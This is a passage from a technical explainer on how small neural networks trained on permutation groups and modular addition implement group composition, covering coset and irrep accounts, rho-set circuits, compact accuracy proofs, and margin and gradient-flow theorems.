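The concentration of the weights in a few irreps also fits both accounts. A function that is constant on the cosets of H can only have components in irreps in which H leaves some nonzero vector unchanged. For H₁, these are the trivial and standard irreps. In the example, the five values of L add up to zero, so the trivial part is zero and only the standard irrep remains. The 25 functions that record which object is in which place are the entries of the permutation matrix, and they span the 16 dimensions of the standard irrep plus a constant. The coset account would therefore also predict the rank of 16 that Chughtai and colleagues measured for this irrep in the embeddings.

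Stander and colleagues looked in the weights for a lookup table of the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) and found one only for the sign irrep. This objection depends on what counts as a lookup table, because the weights do contain linear combinations of matrix entries, although each neuron's combination takes only a few values. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) explains more generally that the full matrix ρ(g) determines g up to the kernel of ρ, whereas the image of a single vector under ρ(g) determines only which coset of the subgroup fixing that vector contains g.

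The best evidence against the matrix account as Chughtai and colleagues stated it is that neurons are constant on cosets. A network could multiply two 4 × 4 matrices using any suitable combinations of their entries, and most combinations take many different values within a coset. The matrix account therefore gives no reason to expect neurons with so few values.

Neurons that test for the same coset also have similar output weights, with an average correlation of 0.81, which supports the coset account. The average is −0.002 for neurons whose subgroups are only conjugate, such as those for H₁ and H₂, even though these neurons often use the same irrep. This low correlation is only weak evidence against matrix multiplication, because neurons that handle different entries of the same matrix could also have uncorrelated output weights.

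Stander and colleagues also argue that the two accounts cannot be equivalent because there are many more subgroups than irreps. S5 has 156 subgroups but only seven irreps, and S6 has 1,455 subgroups but only eleven irreps. The symmetries of a pentagon form a ten-element subgroup of S5. The circuits for this subgroup used one of S5's two five-dimensional irreps in some runs and the other in different runs. Stander and colleagues regard these as the same circuit, whereas the matrix account treats them as two. These subgroup and irrep counts show that neither description can simply replace the other, but they don't show which one describes the network's calculation.

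### What coset constancy leaves open

Wu and colleagues confirm that the neurons in all the networks they examined, including 100 trained on S5, were approximately constant on cosets, and that each neuron used a single irrep. They object that constancy on cosets does not determine the weights closely enough to explain why the networks give the right answers.

Many choices of L and R cancel if and only if the product is in the shared coset, but some of them make poor tests. We could replace the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 in the example with 4, 0.01, 0, −0.01 and −4, and change R to match. The sum would still be zero only when object 5 is in first place. But if j and k were 2 and 3, the neuron or its mirror image would fire with a strength of 0.01, too weak to rule out the wrong candidates. The coset account does not explain why training does not produce such values.

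The output weights are even less constrained. The account only requires them to be lower for candidates in the coset than for candidates outside it, so they can vary widely within each set. It also leaves out the bias, a fixed number that the trained networks add to each candidate's logit, although Wu and colleagues found that this term is large.

They worked out additional conditions under which the coset account does guarantee the right answer for every input. The bias must be zero, and each neuron's output weights must be equal for all candidates outside its coset and lower for those inside. For every pair of different group elements, the network also needs a test that fires whenever the product is the first element and that penalises the second as an answer. The trained networks did not meet these conditions closely.

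The coset account also does not explain why each neuron uses only one irrep. Even for H₁, a function that is constant on cosets can include a constant part, which belongs to the trivial irrep. Most subgroups leave far more freedom. One subgroup of S5 contains the twelve permutations that keep objects 4 and 5 in the last two places, in either order. It has ten left cosets, one for each pair of places that these two objects can occupy, so a function constant on the cosets has ten free values. Such a function can combine the trivial irrep, the standard irrep and a five-dimensional one. To use only the five-dimensional irrep, it must satisfy five equations, one for each place, requiring the values for the four pairs that include that place to add up to zero.

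Stander and colleagues report that the values on the cosets are arranged so that all irreps but one cancel, and say they cannot explain why. They suspect a connection with how training increases the margin between the correct answer and the others. The matrix account, by contrast, starts from irreps but does not explain why neurons would be constant on cosets.

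## Vectors that an irreducible representation permutes

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi, Drori and Gross describe a structure in the weights that explains both why neurons are constant on cosets and why each neuron uses only one irrep. Each neuron is built from a set of vectors that the matrices of an irrep ρ permute. The paper calls such a set a ρ-set.

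### Five vectors in four dimensions

The standard irrep of S5 acts on the four-dimensional space of lists of five numbers that add up to zero. Subtracting the average from every entry of (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) gives b₁ = (0.8, −0.2, −0.2, −0.2, −0.2). The vectors b₂ to b₅ have the 0.8 in the second to fifth places instead. A permutation that moves the contents of place j to place i turns bⱼ into bᵢ. The five vectors form a ρ-set because all 120 matrices permute them. They have the same length, and any two of them form an angle of about 104 degrees.

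In three dimensions, we can picture the vectors in a ρ-set as the corners of a solid. S4 permutes the four corners of a tetrahedron, and A5, the group of even permutations of five objects, permutes the twelve corners of an icosahedron. Wu and colleagues extracted both shapes directly from the weights of trained networks.

Every vector belongs to some ρ-set, because the matrices permute its images under the group. For most vectors in the standard irrep, the 120 images are all different. The set is smaller when more than one permutation leaves the vector unchanged. These permutations form a subgroup called the vector's stabiliser, and the size of the set is the size of the group divided by the size of the stabiliser. The stabiliser of b₅ consists of the 24 permutations that leave object 5 in fifth place, so its ρ-set has 120/24 = 5 vectors.

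### One neuron for each pair of vectors

Wu and colleagues call the two inputs x and y and the candidate answer z, and use a and b for vectors. Up to scaling, a neuron in their circuit has the weights

```
left input:     bᵀ ρ(x) a
right input:   −aᵀ ρ(y) b′
output:        −bᵀ ρ(z) b′
```

Here b and b′ are members of the ρ-set, possibly the same one. The vector a lies in the same space but need not belong to the set. All neurons in the circuit use the same a, and there is one neuron for every pair (b, b′), so the standard irrep has 25. Trained networks often have several neurons for one pair, but their combined strength is the same for every pair. A network usually contains several circuits, and its logits are approximately a weighted sum of their outputs.

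To find this structure, Wu and colleagues first fitted each of a neuron's three weight functions with a d × d matrix of coefficients for the entries of ρ. They guessed, by analogy with modular addition, that the output matrix would be proportional to the product of the two input matrices, and this was approximately true. All three matrices were approximately rank one, and their directions gave the vectors a, b and b′ for each neuron. The researchers then clustered the vectors b and found that the group permutes the clusters.

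For the standard irrep, the formulas reduce to five numbers, a₁ to a₅, where aₖ is the inner product of a and bₖ. These numbers add up to zero but are otherwise arbitrary. In the neuron for the pair (b₁, b₅), the left weight is aₖ if x moves the contents of place k to first place, and the right weight is −aⱼ if y puts object 5 in place j. If the five numbers are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, this is exactly the neuron that, in the coset account, tests for object 5 in first place.

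The ρ-set account also specifies the output weights, which the coset account left open. This neuron's output weight is −0.8 for the 24 candidates with object 5 in first place and 0.2 for all others. The other 24 neurons use the same five numbers to test for other combinations of object and place, and all 25 tests count equally.

### Why the right answer scores highest

The circuit's contribution to the logit of z is the sum over all pairs of vectors in the ρ-set:

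```
f(z)  =  − Σ  bᵀ ρ(z) b′ · ReLU( bᵀ ρ(x) a  −  aᵀ ρ(y) b′ )
```

A change of variables simplifies this sum. Let u = ρ(x⁻¹)b and v = ρ(y)b′. Because the matrices only permute the ρ-set, u runs through the whole set when b does, and v does so when b′ does. The sum therefore contains the same terms in a different order. In a suitable basis, the transpose of ρ(x) is ρ(x⁻¹), and substituting b = ρ(x)u and b′ = ρ(y⁻¹)v gives

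```
f(z)  =  − Σ  uᵀ ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹) v · ReLU( aᵀ(u − v) )
```

The inputs no longer appear in the ReLU, and the score depends only on g = x⁻¹zy⁻¹. Since z = xgy, g is the extra shuffle needed between y and x to obtain z. When z is the right answer, g is the identity. Wu and colleagues call a function with this property bi-equivariant. The architecture doesn't enforce this property, so the networks must learn it.

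When g is the identity, the factor uᵀv is largest for u = v. Those are terms in which the ReLU is zero, so the right answer avoids what would be its largest penalties. For the standard irrep, this argument can be made exact. The score is then a constant minus the penalty

```
Σₘ ReLU( a_g(m) − aₘ )
```

where m runs over the five places and g moves the contents of place m to place g(m). The right answer has no penalty. For any other candidate, the five differences add up to zero, because g only rearranges the numbers a₁ to a₅. If these numbers are all different, at least one difference is positive, so every wrong answer scores lower.

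With the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, the constant is 8, and the penalty is the total number of places by which g moves the five objects. In the earlier example, y turns 12345 into 31254, x swaps the first and fourth places, and the product is 51234. Four of the 120 candidates score as follows:

| Candidate z | Extra shuffle g | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51234 | none | 0 | 8 |
| 53214 | swap places 1 and 2 | 2 | 6 |
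| 15234 | swap places 2 and 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 15243 | reverse the row | 12 | −4 |

This calculation needs 25 neurons, one for each test, while the coset account would use two for each test, or 50 in total. The candidate 15234 differs from the product in the positions of objects 1 and 5. The neuron that tests for object 1 in first place has a preactivation of −4 and does not fire, but the one that tests for object 5 in second place has a preactivation of 4 and fires. One neuron per test is enough because the differences for a wrong candidate cannot all be negative.

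The vector a also determines how far the right answer leads the wrong ones. The smallest lead equals the smallest gap between two of the five numbers. If they were 4, 0.01, 0, −0.01 and −4, the right answer would still win, but by only 0.01. For a vector a of a given length, evenly spaced numbers make the smallest lead as large as possible. Wu and colleagues do not say which vector training will produce, so their account only partly answers their own objection that the coset account permits poor values.

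Wu and colleagues' proof that the correct answer gets the highest score applies only when the functions on the ρ-set split into just the trivial irrep and ρ. In S5, this holds for the sign irrep, the standard irrep and one of the two five-dimensional irreps. For the others, they give only the heuristic argument, though anyone can compute the scores of a particular circuit.

### How the earlier accounts fit together

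As in the matrix account, the score depends on the entries of ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹). The circuit uses a weighted sum of these entries, with weights that depend on a and the ρ-set, rather than multiplying ρ(x) by ρ(y) and then taking a trace. The character is the special case in which the diagonal entries have equal weight and the others have zero weight. With the evenly spaced values in the example, the character explains only about 53% of the variance of the scores. This may be one reason why characters explained only part of the logit variance in the S5 networks of Chughtai and colleagues. They attributed the rest to the ReLUs, but in this circuit much of the unexplained variance comes from the score itself.

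Wu and colleagues also relate the two earlier observations about single neurons. They call a function f on the group a projected ρ-set if f(g) = aᵀρ(g)b, where b has a stabiliser with more than one element. Such a function uses only one irrep because it is a linear combination of the entries of ρ(g). It is also constant on the left cosets of the stabiliser, since f(gh) = f(g) for every h that leaves b unchanged. This explains why the weights for the right input are constant on left cosets. The weights for the left input are constant on right cosets because the ρ-set vector is on the other side of the matrix. The stabilisers of two vectors in the same ρ-set are conjugate, which matches what Stander and colleagues observed for the two subgroups of each neuron.

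Conversely, a function that uses one irrep and is constant on the left cosets of a subgroup H must be a projected ρ-set. Such a function has the form f(g) = tr(Aρ(g)). Since f(gh) = f(g) for every h in H, we can average over H without changing f. The average of the matrices ρ(h) is the projection onto the vectors that H leaves unchanged. If these vectors form the line spanned by b, then f(g) = aᵀρ(g)b for some vector a.

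Wu and colleagues state this result for all subgroups, but it holds only when the subgroup fixes a single line of vectors. For example, the six permutations that leave objects 4 and 5 in place fix both b₄ and b₅. One function gives a point when object 4 is in first place and a point when object 5 is in second place, then subtracts the average. It uses only the standard irrep and is constant on the cosets of this subgroup, but its coefficient matrix has rank two, so it is not a projected ρ-set. This exception does not arise for trained neurons because their coefficient matrices have approximately rank one.

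Neither property is sufficient by itself. The standard character uses one irrep but is not constant on the cosets of any subgroup with more than one element, because it reaches its maximum value of 4 only at the identity. A function that is constant on cosets can combine several irreps. For a single input weight, the ρ-set account therefore amounts to the two earlier observations together. The account also relates a neuron's output weights to its input weights, and the neurons to one another.

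The sign irrep has a cheaper circuit. Writing sgn for the sign, the network can compute

sgn(z) − sgn(z) · |sgn(x) − sgn(y)|  =  sgn(x) · sgn(y) · sgn(z)

with two neurons for the absolute value and a bias for the first term. This also explains the large bias that the coset account left out. The bias is approximately a multiple of sgn(z), and it cancels a term that the sign neurons would otherwise leave behind.

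### Why some irreps are more common

The size of the ρ-set determines how many neurons a complete circuit needs. This may explain why the networks of Chughtai and colleagues learned the standard irrep more often than standard ⊗ sign, although both have dimension four. In standard ⊗ sign, an odd permutation also negates every vector, so the ρ-set must contain the negatives of the five vectors as well. That gives ten vectors and 10² = 100 pairs, compared with 5² = 25 pairs for the standard irrep.

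| Irrep of S5 | Vectors in the smallest ρ-set | Neurons in a complete circuit |
|---|---|---|
| sign | 2 | 2, with a bias |
| standard | 5 | 25 |
| one five-dimensional irrep | 6 | 36 |
| standard ⊗ sign | 10 | 100 |
| the other five-dimensional irrep | 10 | 100 |
| six-dimensional | 20 | 400 |

(For the second five-dimensional irrep, Wu and colleagues list 12 vectors in one table and 10 in another. The stabiliser has 12 elements, so 120/12 = 10 is correct.)

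Wu and colleagues report that the irreps rank in the same order by frequency as by the size of their smallest ρ-set. The six-dimensional irrep never appeared in the 50 S5 networks, possibly because a complete circuit for it would need more than three times the 128 available neurons. The neuron counts explain finer differences less well. Standard ⊗ sign and both five-dimensional irreps were about equally common, although one of the three needs only 36 neurons and the other two need 100. The counts also cannot predict the result of a particular run.

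### Turning an explanation into a proof

Interventions had failed to distinguish the coset account from other explanations, so Wu and colleagues used a stricter test. They asked whether an explanation makes it easier to prove that a network is accurate. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced this method. It applied 102 computer-assisted proof strategies to small transformers trained to find the largest of several numbers, and found that a more faithful understanding of the network led to tighter bounds on its accuracy.

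Running the network on every input gives its exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how it works. Claiming that the accuracy is at least 0% requires no calculation. A useful explanation should make it possible to prove a high lower bound on accuracy with less computation than running every input. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that these two aims conflict, because a tighter bound usually requires a longer proof. On the podcast AXRP (2025), Jason Gross, who worked on both papers, describes such proofs as a way to measure how much an explanation compresses a network.

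For the ρ-set account, the proof is a program that receives the trained weights and a description of each neuron, which names its irrep, its ρ-set vectors and the vector a. It has four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the description exactly. The program checks that the group really permutes the vectors, that a is the same throughout each circuit and that all pairs count equally.
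2. Compute the margin, the smallest lead of the right answer over any wrong answer in the idealised network. Because of bi-equivariance, the lead is the same for all 14,400 input pairs, so one pair is enough.
3. For each input pair, calculate an upper limit on how much the differences between the two networks could reduce this lead.
4. Count the input pairs for which the margin exceeds this limit. The real network must answer all of them correctly, so their share is a lower bound on its accuracy.

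The bound is valid even if the description is wrong, but it will be low, because the idealised network will either be far from the real one or have no margin.

The third step saves computation by not calculating the logits. A brute-force check of every input combines 128 neurons into 120 logits for each of 14,400 pairs, which takes about 221 million multiplications. The program instead calculates the neurons' activations for each pair and uses the overall size of the differences in the weights to bound the difference in the logits. Its running time grows with the square of the group's size, while the running time of brute force grows with the cube.

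### Results for 100 networks

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5, each with 128 neurons. The program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force, and proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 networks. Inspecting the weights showed that 55 networks fitted the ρ-set account, and the average bound for these was 91.7%. The average over all 100 was 50.4%, so the average for the 45 that did not fit was close to zero. The actual accuracy of all 100 networks was almost perfect.

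The 0.75 seconds do not include the time spent searching for the description. The step that clusters the vectors is unreliable, so the researchers ran the search several times for each network and kept the description that gave the best bound. The bound is still valid, but the complete procedure is not a faster way to test a network. The running time is useful as a measure of how much the explanation simplifies the check.

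A similar program for the coset account gave an accuracy bound of 0% for every network, including one for which the ρ-set program proved 100%. The coset program averages each input weight over the cosets and assumes the worst case for everything the account does not specify. The resulting idealised networks still had a positive margin, but their possible difference from the real networks was larger than that margin. Training the networks without a bias did not raise the bound, perhaps because training then added the same pattern to the output weights.

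The bound of 0% does not refute the coset account, whose basic observation holds for all 100 networks. Wu and colleagues had to make choices when turning the informal explanation into a program, and they acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been too strict. A failed bound can mean that the explanation is wrong, that it is incomplete or that the proof uses it badly. A high bound is much stronger evidence, because it verifies that the real network is close enough to the idealised one to give the same answers. But a high bound does not rule out other descriptions of the same weights. For the standard irrep, one could describe the ρ-set circuit as 25 coset tests with specified values, and this more precise coset account would also give a high bound.

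Wu and colleagues also replaced the weights of the 55 networks with idealised versions. The loss decreased in every case, which suggests that the remaining differences are mostly noise rather than a part of the calculation that the account missed. Their attempts to prove bounds on the loss gave no meaningful results, so the proofs show that the networks give the right answers but not with how much confidence.

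### Networks that depart from the account

The other 45 networks departed from the account in one or both of two ways. In some, the vector a varied among neurons of the same irrep. The change of variables then fails, because the preactivation still depends on the inputs through a. These networks had higher losses and larger weights than the others, so training had probably settled on a poorer solution. Although their vectors a varied, they all lay in a plane.

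In other networks, some pairs (b, b′) had no neuron. Replacing b with ρ(x⁻¹)b then no longer just reorders the terms, because it may turn a term that is present into one that is missing. Wu and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that these networks approximate the complete sum with some of its terms, as the networks for modular addition approximate an integral over phases.

A network trained on addition modulo 113 might have to approximate. No rotation except the identity leaves a nonzero vector unchanged, so the smallest ρ-set of any frequency has 113 vectors. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every pair, or 113² = 12,769 neurons, whereas the transformer of Nanda and colleagues has about 87 per frequency. Only the networks trained on permutations have enough neurons for every pair.

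Missing pairs were also more common in networks trained on groups whose ρ-sets are large relative to the group. The account did not fit 48 of 100 networks trained on S4 and 78 of 100 trained on A5. The icosahedron's twelve corners require 144 neurons. Wu and colleagues gave the A5 networks 256 and reduced the weight decay, but this had little effect on the number of missing pairs. They could still prove useful bounds for some networks trained on each group.

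Wu and colleagues found a pattern in single neurons that held more generally than the complete circuit. In every finite group they examined, the output matrix was approximately proportional to the product of the input matrices. Some complex irreps have no equivalent form with real matrices, so they converted these into real matrices of twice the size. The coefficient matrices then had approximately rank two, or rank four for a type of irrep related to the quaternions, a number system with three imaginary units. In the rank-two case, the two singular values were equal and the two directions were complex conjugates. This suggests that the neuron uses a single rank-one matrix over the complex numbers and takes its real part.

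## What training provably selects when activations are squared

A network can solve these tasks without irrep circuits. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) constructs a network that adds every input pair correctly even though its neurons mix many frequencies. Accuracy alone therefore cannot explain why training produces irreps. For neurons that square their preactivations, researchers have proved what else favours irreps.

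Let l, r and w be a neuron's weight functions for the left input, the right input and the output. Its activation is

(l(a) + r(b))²  =  l(a)² + 2 l(a) r(b) + r(b)².

The neuron's average lead is what it adds to the logit of the right answer minus what it adds to the logit of the average candidate, averaged over all input pairs. The terms l(a)² and r(b)² contribute nothing to it, because when either input is fixed, the product ab takes every value equally often as the other input varies. If the values of w average zero, the average lead is twice the average of l(a) · r(b) · w(ab).

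This expression splits into one part for each nontrivial irrep. Let L, R and W be the neuron's coefficient matrices for an irrep ρ, so l(g) contains the term tr(Lρ(g)), and likewise for r and w. The irrep's part of the average lead is then proportional to tr(W\*RL), where W\* is the conjugate transpose of W. For addition, this part is the product of three wave strengths and the cosine of the phase difference φ + ψ − χ, where χ is the output phase. The exact results are for squared activations because a ReLU has no expansion with so few terms.

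The product of l, r and w is largest when all three are concentrated in the same frequency. Suppose each has length 1. If all three use only that frequency and their phases agree, the product is 1. If each is split equally between two frequencies, its strength at each is 0.71, so each frequency contributes 0.35 and the total is only 0.71. The same applies to singular values. Within one irrep, rank-two matrices with equal singular values reach only 0.71 of what rank-one matrices reach. The best neuron of a given size therefore uses one irrep and rank-one coefficient matrices.

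### The largest margin

The margin for an input pair is the right answer's logit minus the highest wrong logit, and the network's margin is the smallest of these over all pairs. Larger weights produce larger margins, so networks have to be compared at a fixed weight size. Morwani and colleagues measure this size with the L₂,₃ norm, which adds up the cubes of the lengths of the neurons' weight vectors and takes the cube root. Multiplying a neuron's weights by a positive number λ multiplies both its output and its cubed length by λ³, so replacing one strong neuron with several weaker copies that have the same total output leaves the norm unchanged.

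An earlier theorem connects margins to training. If the loss is cross-entropy plus a penalty on the norm, then as the penalty shrinks to zero, the network with the lowest loss approaches the largest margin possible for its size. Morwani and colleagues find this maximum with a certificate argument:

1. Replace the margin with an average over all input pairs, and replace the highest wrong logit with a weighted average of the wrong logits. The result is never smaller than the margin, and it is a sum of separate contributions from the neurons.
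2. Find the single neurons that contribute most for their size.
3. Combine such neurons into a network in which all input pairs have the same margin and all wrong answers with positive weight tie for second place. For this network, the average equals the margin, so no other network can have a larger one.

The argument also covers every other network with the maximum margin, because each must reach the same average and so can contain only neurons from step 2.

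For addition modulo a prime p > 2, equal weights on all wrong answers work. Morwani and colleagues prove that if the network has at least 4(p − 1) neurons (448 for p = 113), then in every maximum-margin network each neuron uses one frequency, its output phase is the sum of its input phases, and each of the (p − 1)/2 frequencies occurs in at least one neuron. All the frequencies occur because the wrong answers get the same logit, which leaves a single peak at a + b, like the scores of 6 and −1 in the example with seven numbers. Such a peak contains every frequency, and since each neuron can supply only one, the network needs at least one neuron for each.

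In experiments on modular addition with squared activations and a small L₂,₃ penalty, the margin approached the predicted maximum, and almost all of each neuron's power was at a single frequency. With ReLUs and an ordinary penalty on squared weights, the strongest frequency held about 90% of the power.

### Weighting the wrong answers in S5

The second theorem by Morwani and colleagues covers groups whose irreps can all be written with real matrices, including all the groups Sₙ. Under a condition on the characters, every neuron of a maximum-margin network uses a single nontrivial irrep, and every nontrivial irrep appears. A width of 2Σd³ is enough, where the sum runs over the dimensions d of the nontrivial irreps. For S₅, this is 2 · (1 + 64 + 64 + 125 + 125 + 216) = 1,190 neurons. The trace of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹) is a sum of d³ products, each with one entry from each matrix. Two neurons can compute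 the product of an entry of ρ(a) and an entry of ρ(b), because (x + y)² − (x − y)² = 4xy, and their output weights multiply it by the entry of ρ(c⁻¹), so each irrep needs at most 2d³ neurons.

Equal weights on the wrong answers do not work here. With equal weights, the largest average lead of a neuron of fixed size is proportional to 1/√d, so the best neurons would all use the sign irrep, which cannot solve the task alone. The wrong answers need unequal weights, chosen so that the best neurons of all the nontrivial irreps are equally good. Solving for these weights shows that the weight of a wrong answer c must be proportional to

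−Σ d^1.5 · χ(abc⁻¹),

with the sum again over the nontrivial irreps. A weight cannot be negative, and the condition in the theorem is that this expression is positive for every wrong answer. For S5, the values are:

| Type of abc⁻¹ | Wrong answers of this type | −Σ d^1.5 · χ | Share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| one swap | 10 | 1.00 | 3.8% |
| two separate swaps | 15 | 6.03 | 34.2% |
| cycle of three | 20 | 5.36 | 40.5% |
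| cycle of four | 30 | 1.00 | 11.3% |
| cycle of three and a swap | 20 | 1.00 | 7.5% |
| cycle of five | 24 | 0.30 | 2.7% |

All six values are positive, though the last only barely. As Morwani and colleagues note, the condition holds for permutations of up to five objects. In S6, it fails for permutations that consist of a cycle of four and a swap, where the expression is about −10.3. When the condition fails, each neuron of a maximum-margin network still uses one irrep, but only some irreps appear and only some types of wrong answer tie for second place.

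Morwani and colleagues also trained a network with squared activations on S5. Its margin approached the predicted maximum, every neuron ended up with one irrep, and larger irreps had more neurons.

### Why ReLU networks use fewer irreps

The ReLU networks of Chughtai and colleagues learned only some of the irreps, such as two to four of the six nontrivial ones for S5. The theorem doesn't apply to these networks, and several differences from its setting could explain why they learned fewer. The S5 networks without attention had only 128 neurons, while the construction needs 432 for the six-dimensional irrep alone. Their weight decay also did not shrink to zero. Once a few irreps give the right answer by a wide margin, adding another may reduce the loss by less than it increases the weight penalty.

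What training selects also depends on the form of the weight penalty. Ordinary weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights. With squared activations, this favours a few strong neurons over many weak ones, because a neuron's output grows with the cube of its weights. Replacing one neuron whose weight vector has length 1 with two that each produce half its output raises the sum of squares from 1 to 1.26. In a single hidden layer of ReLUs, the same replacement leaves the sum unchanged, because output grows with the square of the weights.

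But the networks of Chughtai and colleagues multiply a trained embedding by a second matrix before the ReLUs. Penalising the squared entries of both matrices amounts to penalising the sum of the singular values of their product, which favours a low-rank product and therefore few irreps. Results for addition fit this explanation. ReLU networks with one hidden layer and no trained embedding used about p/2 frequencies, which is nearly all of them, while networks with embeddings used far fewer.

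### Full solutions from partial ones

The margin theorem for addition needs eight neurons per frequency, but fewer can be enough. *Composing Global Solutions to Reasoning Tasks via Algebraic Objects in Neural Nets* (Tian, 2024) studies the exact solutions for commutative groups, using squared activations and a squared-error loss. This loss depends on the weights only through sums over the neurons of products of three Fourier coefficients. It is zero if the one wanted sum for each frequency equals 1 and all the unwanted sums equal 0. The wanted sums correspond to the average lead, and the unwanted ones to the terms that balanced phases cancel.

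Tian defines addition and multiplication for networks, which may have different widths. Adding two networks places their neurons side by side. Multiplying them forms one new neuron from each pair of neurons, one from each network, by multiplying their Fourier coefficients. Adding networks adds each of the sums in the loss, and multiplying networks multiplies them. An unwanted sum that is zero in either network is therefore zero in their product, so multiplying two networks that each solve part of the problem can produce a full solution.

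For example, take these two partial solutions at a single frequency, where each neuron's output phase is the sum of its input phases φ and ψ:

| Network | Input phases (φ, ψ) | Unwanted terms that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Two neurons | (0°, 0°), (0°, 180°) | those with 2φ, 2ψ and 2φ + 2ψ |
| Three neurons | (0°, 0°), (120°, 120°), (240°, 240°) | the two with φ − ψ |
| Their product | (0°, 0°), (120°, 120°), (240°, 240°), (0°, 180°), (120°, 300°), (240°, 60°) | none |

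Multiplying coefficients adds their phases, which gives the six pairs in the last row. The two small networks leave different terms of the earlier nine-neuron calculation uncancelled, so their product cancels all eight terms.

About 95% of the solutions that Tian obtained by gradient descent with weight decay matched his constructions, which use four or six neurons per frequency. A network can also solve the task exactly by memorising the whole table, but his construction for this needs one neuron per input pair, or 12,769 neurons for addition modulo 113. Tian's analysis of the training dynamics indicates that weight decay favours the smaller solutions.

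### How gradient flow changes a single neuron

The margin theorem describes the best possible network, which training may not reach. He and colleagues follow the weights from their random starting values under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. They divide training into two stages. In the first, each neuron's three weight functions change direction but keep length 1, and a small fixed factor multiplies the neuron's output. In the second, the directions stay fixed and the factors grow.

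While this factor is small, all logits are close to zero, and softmax gives every candidate nearly the same probability. To a first approximation, the cross-entropy loss is a constant minus a multiple of the sum of the neurons' average leads. Each neuron therefore changes independently of the others, in the direction that increases its average lead fastest. He and colleagues call this average lead, up to a constant factor, the neuron's energy.

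They prove that under this approximation, with probability 1 over the starting weights, each neuron converges to a single nontrivial irrep, together with its conjugate if the two differ. Its three coefficient matrices become rank one, and each becomes a positive multiple of a product of the other two: W of RL, L of R\*W, and R of WL\*. Up to positive factors, this means that

L = uv\*,   R = su\*,   W = sv\*

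for some vectors u, v and s. Each pair of matrices shares a vector. If the irrep is one-dimensional, the condition reduces to the rule that the output phase is the sum of the input phases.

The ReLU neurons that Wu and colleagues found in permutation networks have exactly this form, with their vector a as u, b as v and −b′ as s. But in those networks b and b′ come from a small set of vectors that the group permutes, which makes the neurons constant on cosets. With squared activations, the average lead is the same for all unit vectors u, v and s, and the random starting weights are equally likely to point in any direction. The theorem therefore explains the single irrep, the rank of one and the vector shared by the two inputs, but the coset pattern must have another cause, such as the ReLU or the way neurons influence one another later in training.

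### Why the other equilibria do not matter

The energy also has zero slope at many other settings of the weights, where the neuron would stop changing. One example is a neuron with its strength divided equally between two frequencies, where the products of strengths add up to 0.707. If the strengths shift slightly, from 0.71 each to 0.77 and 0.64, the total rises to 0.715, and it keeps rising as the stronger frequency grows. Such a point is a saddle, and almost any disturbance moves the neuron away from it. Stopping points with matrices of rank two or higher are also saddles. He and colleagues prove that the starting weights from which a neuron ends at a saddle have total volume zero. Because weights of fixed length lie on spheres, the proof extends a known result for ordinary gradient descent to continuous flows on curved surfaces.

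A separate argument rules out equilibria with negative energy, except with probability zero. The differences between the squared lengths of L, R and W for each irrep all grow or shrink by a common factor. If the energy approached a negative value, any nonzero difference would grow exponentially, which is impossible because the total lengths are fixed. A neuron could therefore reach such an equilibrium only if all the differences were exactly zero at the start, which has probability zero. A similar argument rules out equilibria in which only the trivial irrep remains.

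The remaining equilibria are rank-one and lie in a single nontrivial irrep. For real irreps, their energy is proportional to 1/√d, where d is the irrep's dimension, so neurons in large irreps have less than the highest possible energy. These neurons stay in large irreps because no small change in the weights increases their energy. Random starting weights often lead to large irreps because they contain more of them than of small ones.

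### A test on a group of 21 elements

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Group Representations* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests the theorem on a group in which order matters. Its elements are the 21 maps that send x to mx + t modulo 7, where m is 1, 2 or 4 and t is any integer from 0 to 6. This group has three one-dimensional irreps and two three-dimensional ones, which are complex conjugates of each other; the permutation groups have no such pairs. The paper reports that a network with 512 neurons answered all 441 input pairs correctly. After 10,000 steps of the first stage, each neuron had nearly all its strength in one irrep and its conjugate. The ratio of the second singular value to the first had fallen from near 1 to near 0, and the matrices were almost exactly proportional to the products in the theorem.

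In the second stage, the factors grew roughly with the logarithm of time and the loss fell towards zero. He and colleagues prove this behaviour for a sufficiently wide network whose neurons share one factor, provided that the right answer already has the highest logit for every pair. For groups in which order matters, they observed this condition but did not prove it. The theorem about single neurons is not enough to prove it, because correct answers also require the neurons' unwanted terms to cancel.

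The setting excludes much of ordinary training. Training on the complete table rules out grokking, and the fixed lengths rule out weight decay. The theorem also describes what happens as time goes to infinity under the approximate loss, whereas He and colleagues bound the difference between the approximate and true weights only over finite times, and their bound grows exponentially. A smaller output factor slows the neurons and the growth of the bound equally, and also makes the bound smaller. For any fixed amount of progress, a small enough factor therefore keeps the approximate weights close to the true ones.

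### Uniform spread in commutative groups

For commutative groups, He and colleagues also describe how the neurons are distributed among the irreps. They assume shared weights for the two inputs and a group in which no nontrivial irrep equals its own conjugate, as in addition modulo an odd number. In the limit of many neurons, each nontrivial irrep receives an equal share of the neurons, and the phases within each irrep spread evenly around the circle. This happens because all the irreps are one-dimensional over the complex numbers, so none has an advantage in the random starting weights. The unwanted terms then cancel as in modular addition, and the right answer gets the highest logit.

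The proof also gives convergence rates. If a neuron contains only one irrep and its conjugate, the time to reduce the phase error to ε grows only with log(1/ε). If the phases already agree and, in each irrep, the input and output weights start with equal strength, the initially strongest irrep's lead grows exponentially. Each rate assumes that the other process has already finished, but in real training the phases change while the irreps compete.

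### Learning one irrep after another

He and colleagues treat neurons as independent, which is reasonable only while the logits are small. *Sequential Group Composition* analyses what happens once some neurons have grown enough to affect the output, using squared error and starting weights close to zero. At first, all neurons are nearly inactive and turn towards the irrep with the largest average lead. When some of these neurons become large, the loss drops sharply and the network has learned that irrep. The remaining error no longer contains it, so the other neurons turn towards the next one. The loss therefore falls in steps, and a wide enough network eventually learns every irrep present in the encoding of its inputs.

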